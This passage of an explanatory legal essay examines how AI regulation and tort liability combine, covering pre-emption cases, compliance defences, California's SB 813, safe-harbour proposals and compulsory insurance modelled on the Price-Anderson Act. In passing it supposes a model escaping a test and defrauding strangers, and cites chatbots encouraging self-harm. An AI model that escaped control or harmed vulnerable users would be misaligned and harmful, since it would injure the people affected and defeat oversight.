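Pre-emption follows from the constitutional rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can displace state claims expressly in a statute. A court can also find that a state claim conflicts with federal law, either because the company could not obey both state and federal law or because the claim would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

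### *Riegel* and *Wyeth*

In 1996 a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's coronary artery with a balloon catheter made by Medtronic when the catheter burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The doctor had inflated the balloon beyond the pressure stated on the label, but Riegel and his wife also blamed the design and sued Medtronic under New York law.

The catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had gone through *premarket approval*, the FDA's most demanding review of medical devices, on which the agency spent about 1,200 hours per application. After approval, the manufacturer needed the FDA's permission to make any change that affected safety. The federal statute forbids states to impose any "requirement" on such a device that differs from the federal requirements or adds to them. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that a duty under state tort law counts as a requirement, so the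 state-law claims against the manufacturer failed. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

The thoroughness of the FDA's review mattered. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let a claim proceed over a pacemaker that reached the market by a quicker route. The FDA spent about 20 hours on each application by that route and mainly checked that the device was equivalent to an older one.

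Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, fared better in her suit against the drug company Wyeth. In 2000 a clinic injected her with Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons had to amputate her forearm. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of this danger but did not rule out the injection method the clinic used. A jury awarded her $7.4 million.

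In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld Levine's claim by six votes to three. Congress had written a pre-emption clause for devices but not for prescription drugs, and FDA rules let Wyeth strengthen its warning without waiting for approval. The Court also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers know more about their products than the agency does, especially once new risks emerge after sale.

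A frontier developer resembles Wyeth more than Medtronic. It can add a safeguard overnight without anyone's permission, and it learns about new dangers before the government does. No US agency approves its models, so it has no federal decision to rely on. Government testers may have praised Fable 5's safeguards, but that was not legal approval.

Even if Congress created an approval procedure, it would be hard to apply to AI models, because developers change them much more often than Medtronic changed its catheter. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that some models receive small updates almost weekly. An approval that covered only the tested version would soon be out of date, while one that also covered later versions would protect models that no official had examined.

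### Which answer suits immature standards?

A full defence works well only if the regulator's standard is good. In the earlier example, isolating the test machines cost $1 million a year and reduced expected damages by $2 million. If the regulator has not thought of this precaution, a developer with a full defence owes no damages whether it isolates the machines or not, so it would spend $1 million and save nothing. If compliance is only evidence, and the developer expects to lose three cases out of four despite complying, isolation saves it an expected $1.5 million, which is still more than the precaution costs.

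Supporters of a full defence can reply that treating compliance only as evidence gives developers too little certainty. A developer may spend heavily to meet a standard written by the best available experts, and a jury moved by a grieving family's testimony may still decide that the developer should have done more. Two juries may also disagree about the same model. A developer that fears this may withhold a useful product or spend money on precautions that impress a jury but protect nobody. A defence also gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme.

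If complying with regulations has no effect on liability, developers keep looking for precautions that the regulator has missed, which is valuable while nobody knows which precautions work. But meeting a voluntary standard then brings no benefit in court, so fewer companies may adopt one. Federal pre-emption replaces 50 sets of state rules with one, but a gap in the federal standard then leaves people in every state unprotected, and no state court can fill it.

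Treating compliance as evidence seems best for now. A court can give compliance great weight if the standard is demanding and up to date, and very little if it is vague, and lawsuits can expose gaps that the regulator then closes. A full defence could become reasonable for particular risks once regulators know how to test for them. That defence should cover only the risk that the regulator examined, and a developer that hid information, as Cruise and Boeing did, should lose it.

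### What a broken rule or a defied halt proves

Several of the claimants suing OpenAI over ChatGPT rely on *negligence per se*, a doctrine that treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness. They do not have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, because the legislature has already set that standard. Courts generally apply the doctrine only if the statute is meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred, and the defendant has no good excuse for breaking it. The claimant must still prove causation and damage.

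An English case, *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), shows why the purpose of the rule matters. A shipowner ignored a legal duty to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claimant lost because the rule existed to stop disease from spreading between animals. The same reasoning would apply if a law required developers to block instructions for making biological weapons and one developer left out the filter. People injured by such a weapon could rely on the breach, but a patient who received dangerous advice about medication could not, even if the filter would have happened to block that advice.

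States differ in how much weight they give to a breach of a rule. In some, an unexcused breach establishes that the defendant was careless, while others treat it only as evidence. California presumes that the defendant was careless but allows it to prove otherwise. A developer's breach of a reporting rule may not help a claimant much in any state. If the developer reports an incident on day 20 instead of day 15, the claimant has to show that the earlier report would have prevented the harm.

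A halt is an order to one company rather than a general standard of conduct, so a court might not apply negligence per se to a developer that defies it. The order could still prove that the developer knew of the danger, which would help to show recklessness and might justify punitive damages. It would also make causation easier to prove, because the model could not have caused the harm if the developer had halted it.

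Whether defying an order shows carelessness about a particular harm depends on why the authority issued the order. Suppose Anthropic had defied the Commerce Department's order in June, and Fable 5 had then given an American teenager harmful medical advice. The department had cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, so Anthropic's defiance would not show that it had been careless about medical advice.

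Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use safety improvements that a defendant made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless before it, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. The rule would probably stop Hugging Face from using OpenAI's voluntary pauses to prove negligence in federal court. Many federal courts do not apply it to measures that an authority forced on the defendant, so a jury might hear about a halt that a regulator ordered. A judge can still exclude that evidence as misleading.

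### How the EU's directive uses regulation

The EU's Product Liability Directive explicitly links regulation and damages. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider, among other things, product safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements, and any recall or other safety intervention by an authority or a responsible company. According to a recital, an intervention does not by itself create a presumption that the product is defective.

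A breach of a mandatory safety requirement has a stronger effect, because the court must then presume that the product is defective. Under Article 10, however, the presumption applies only if the requirement is intended to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. As in *Gorris*, a breach of a rule with a different purpose does not help the claimant.

If the European Commission withdrew a chatbot's underlying model because it was too good at hacking, a user whom the chatbot had encouraged to harm himself could mention the withdrawal in court. But the withdrawal would have little to do with his injury, and he would still have to prove a defect. If he showed instead that the chatbot lacked a legally required safeguard against encouraging self-harm, the company would have to prove that the chatbot was not defective. Lawyers will probably argue about whether the AI Act's duties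 for general-purpose models count as such safety requirements, because many of them concern risks to society as a whole rather than to individual users.

Under the directive, a developer can be liable for a defective chatbot even if the chatbot passed every compulsory test and met every other legal requirement. Article 11 makes a narrow exception for defects caused by the requirements themselves. If the law forced a developer to install a particular filter, and the filter blocked an urgent medical warning, the developer could escape liability.

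### California's SB 813

A *safe harbour* is protection from liability in exchange for meeting stated conditions. California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed one for AI in a March 2025 bill, SB 813. The state's attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A company sued over an injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the product was certified at the time. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

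The committee's analysis called this near-total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts cars using it on the road anyway. If one of those cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for problems, since they could be liable only if intent were proved. Certifiers might lower their standards to attract customers, and the attorney general could do little more than revoke their authority. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

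Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of claimants' lawyers, argued that a company could already use compliance with a good standard to show that it had taken care, and that a poor standard should not take away an injured person's rights. Business groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not define terms such as "heightened care".

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a *rebuttable presumption* that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. A claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence, and it no longer protected companies that merely used the product. This version was still in the bill in May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January 2026, the bill summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed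 no protection from lawsuits.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records a much weaker provision, a July amendment about audits. A version of it is in the act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The act does not require developers to have an audit, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make them liable.

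The safe harbour therefore did not survive. A developer can cite an audit as evidence of care, but a California court would probably have allowed that anyway. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the clause's meaning is unclear but that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. Claimants may also be able to use an audit, because the clause refers only to an audit having taken place, not to the developer having passed it. A report listing weaknesses that the developer then ignored would be valuable evidence against it.

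The act lets developers pay their auditors market rates, but the payment must not depend on the audit's result. It gave a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for designated auditors. Nine days after signing the act, Newsom brought that deadline forward to May 2027. He also told the agency to work with experts on whether auditors should be based at frontier developers and whether models should have a government-verified "kill switch", which would help the state enforce a halt.

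### Ball's case for a stronger bargain

Ball's 2025 proposal, published while he was a fellow at Fathom, would give developers more in return for accepting oversight. The government would authorise and supervise competing private bodies. A developer that chose to join one and proved that it met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over what its users do with its models.

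Ball compares AI to other technologies on which the whole economy relies. If someone defrauds people by telephone, the victims cannot sue the telephone company. An electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer misuses the power. Ball also thinks the usual rule limiting liability to foreseeable harm fails for AI, because people use intelligence in everything they do, so almost any misuse of an intelligent system is foreseeable.

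He also doubts that lawsuits compensate people efficiently. By most estimates, only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the US compensation programme for vaccine injuries. Few cases go to trial, so courts give other companies little guidance. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries.

Ball's safe harbour would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes. He also writes that if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, its developer "could and likely should" face liability. The safe harbour would therefore not protect OpenAI from a claim over the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no misuse by a user.

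The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks because a telephone company only carries the swindler's call, while an AI model can write the script, choose the victims and make the calls. Ball acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the comparison supports protecting AI developers only if their oversight is equally serious. His proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, but those safeguards would have to withstand pressure from a handful of very large customers.

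Defining misuse would also be difficult. In the *Raine* case, OpenAI blames the teenager's death partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT. If a court accepted that description, a safe harbour for user misuse could defeat a claim about how the product treats a vulnerable person. A legislature could avoid this by protecting developers only from claims by third parties whom a user deliberately harmed. Those third parties would have to recover damages from the user, who may have no money.

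The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warns legislators against creating expectations too early about what rules should exist and who should certify compliance. Once developers have paid for a certificate, they have an interest in defending the standard behind it, even if researchers find a better one.

### Federal proposals to displace state claims

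In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing special liability rules for AI, but it made an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, so an ordinary negligence claim would probably have survived.

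The wording of such a clause can decide many cases. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller had struck and killed a woman, and her husband argued that the engine should have had a propeller guard. Federal law barred states from imposing their own safety "law or regulation" on boat equipment. The Supreme Court held that this phrase did not cover claims based on past judicial decisions, so he could sue. Six years later, the Court rejected Riegel's claim because the clause in that case used the word "requirement" instead.

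In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft legislation to pre-empt some of them. An executive order cannot by itself displace a claim under state law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If penalising included awarding damages, this could protect OpenAI from claims over the Florida State University shooting. Ball would give similar protection only to developers that met a safety standard.

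The *Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released in June 2026, would create more federal oversight. Large frontier developers would have to hire federally licensed auditors to check their compliance and assess their risk management twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A federal centre could refer problems to the attorney general. Pre-emption would be easier to justify with such audits than without any federal standard. But the auditors would assess a company's procedures, whereas in *Riegel* the FDA had approved the design of the catheter itself.

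### Insurance as a condition of a licence

The law can also link regulation to liability by refusing a licence to developers that could not pay for the harm they might cause. A developer would have to show an insurance policy, a guarantee from a financial institution or sufficient assets of its own, and would lose its licence if the cover lapsed. This reduces the judgment-proof problem because the money for compensation is secured before an accident happens.

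California already requires a company to prove that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests driverless cars on public roads. A company with only that much money could not have paid in full the reported settlement between Cruise and the woman whom one of its cars dragged.

If developers must have insurance to operate and no insurer will sell it, the requirement works like a ban. That may be sensible if insurers have studied the developer and found it dangerous. But if they refuse only because they don't understand the technology, private companies will have stopped an activity without determining how risky it is. The law would then need an alternative, such as a government guarantee.

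### Nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act

The United States has combined licensing with compulsory insurance for nuclear reactors since 1957. In the 1950s, insurers would not cover the full cost of a severe accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to the end of 2065. The act now provides compensation in two layers:

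1. The operator of a large reactor must have $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers offer for one site.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute, whoever was at fault. Each owes up to about $166 million per reactor, payable in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers together provide more than $16 billion.

The industry owes nothing beyond that sum. Congress has promised to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate everyone, but victims cannot enforce that promise in court. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion, so a similar accident could exhaust the American fund long before everyone was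 compensated.

In exchange for the cap, companies give up some defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and claimants then do not have to prove carelessness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, decides whether an accident qualifies. It decided that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island did not, but insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over it.

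The insurance does not limit the NRC's power to shut a reactor. After the meltdown, the agency kept the undamaged reactor next door closed until 1985. In March 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room, although nobody had been hurt and no insurer had paid a claim.

Obeying the NRC does not excuse a company from paying damages either. Karen Silkwood, who worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated in 1974, and her father later sued the plant's owner, Kerr-McGee. The company argued that it had largely complied with federal rules. Congress had put a federal agency in charge of nuclear safety, which states may not regulate, but had left compensation largely to state courts. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court therefore held that federal law did not bar an award of $10 million in punitive damages under state law.

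An AI version would have far fewer contributors. If five frontier developers promised $10 billion each, the pool would total $50 billion, or 2.5% of the $2 trillion in harm from the earlier example. Capping liability at that level would also weaken developers' incentive to prevent greater harm, just as limited assets do. Without a cap, however, insurers might refuse to cover them.

### When insurers make developers safer

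Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this *moral hazard*. A developer that pays a fixed premium and has full cover for a $50 million break-in saves nothing by spending $1 million to isolate its test machines. If the insurer inspects the machines and cuts the premium by $1.5 million when they are isolated, the developer will spend the $1 million.

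Trout asks when insurers' inspections, discounts and safety research outweigh moral hazard. His December 2025 paper finds that they could do so for frontier AI, but that the market is unlikely to produce this result without a carefully designed legal requirement. He recommends four features:

- **Catastrophic risks only.** Customers already avoid products that often fail in small ways, so insurers have less to add there. For a new and modest risk, they tend to sell limited cover and wait for claims to reveal the danger. They cannot do that with a catastrophe, so they have to model it in advance.
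- **One specialised insurer for a few large developers.** Competing insurers may charge too little in order to win customers. Ideally, the insurer would be a *mutual*, which its policyholders own, so each developer would have a financial reason to care about the others' safety.
- **No pure captives.** A captive is an insurer that belongs to the company it insures. A developer that bought cover from its own subsidiary would satisfy the requirement on paper without an outsider assessing the risk.
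- **Liability without proof of fault, or channelled to one company.** Insurers can cut their losses by preventing accidents or by helping customers avoid blame, for example by keeping fewer records. Clear, strict liability leaves less room for legal manoeuvres and makes prevention the better investment.

The evidence comes from other industries. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it can increase frequent, minor pollution but reduce catastrophic releases, such as leaks from storage tanks. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the government intervened, and insurers then worked hard to model the risk. Insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention, and a frontier developer's policy would easily be that large.

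This approach suits some AI risks poorly. Insurers struggle to reduce losses from deliberate crime, which would include attacks using a model. They also find it hard to price risks when the technology or the law changes quickly, and both are changing quickly for AI. Insurance may therefore do more to prevent accidents in a developer's own tests than to prevent misuse by its customers.

A single insurer would also have great power if developers could not get a licence without its policy. It could halt a developer by refusing cover, without the hearing or statement of reasons that a public authority would normally have to provide. If developers owned the insurer, the largest could use it to keep out a new competitor. A legislature that adopted this design would need to let rejected developers appeal and let the regulator order a halt even when the insurer was satisfied.

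### What each combination leaves uncovered

| Combination | Example | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction only | The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Compensation for anyone already injured, and dangers that the authority misses or has no power to stop |
| Liability only | Private claims over ChatGPT's conversations with users | Losses larger than the developer's assets, harm that nobody can trace or sue over, and dangers that have not yet hurt anyone |
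| Both, independent | The grounding of the 737 MAX and the families' lawsuits | Losses larger than the company's assets, and uncertainty for a company that meets the standard but may still have to pay |
| Both, linked by a compliance defence | *Riegel*, and SB 813 as first proposed | Victims of a product that met an inadequate standard, and precautions beyond what the standard requires |
| Both, linked by compulsory insurance | The Price-Anderson Act | Losses above the cap or the amount insured, and harm for which nobody has a legal claim |
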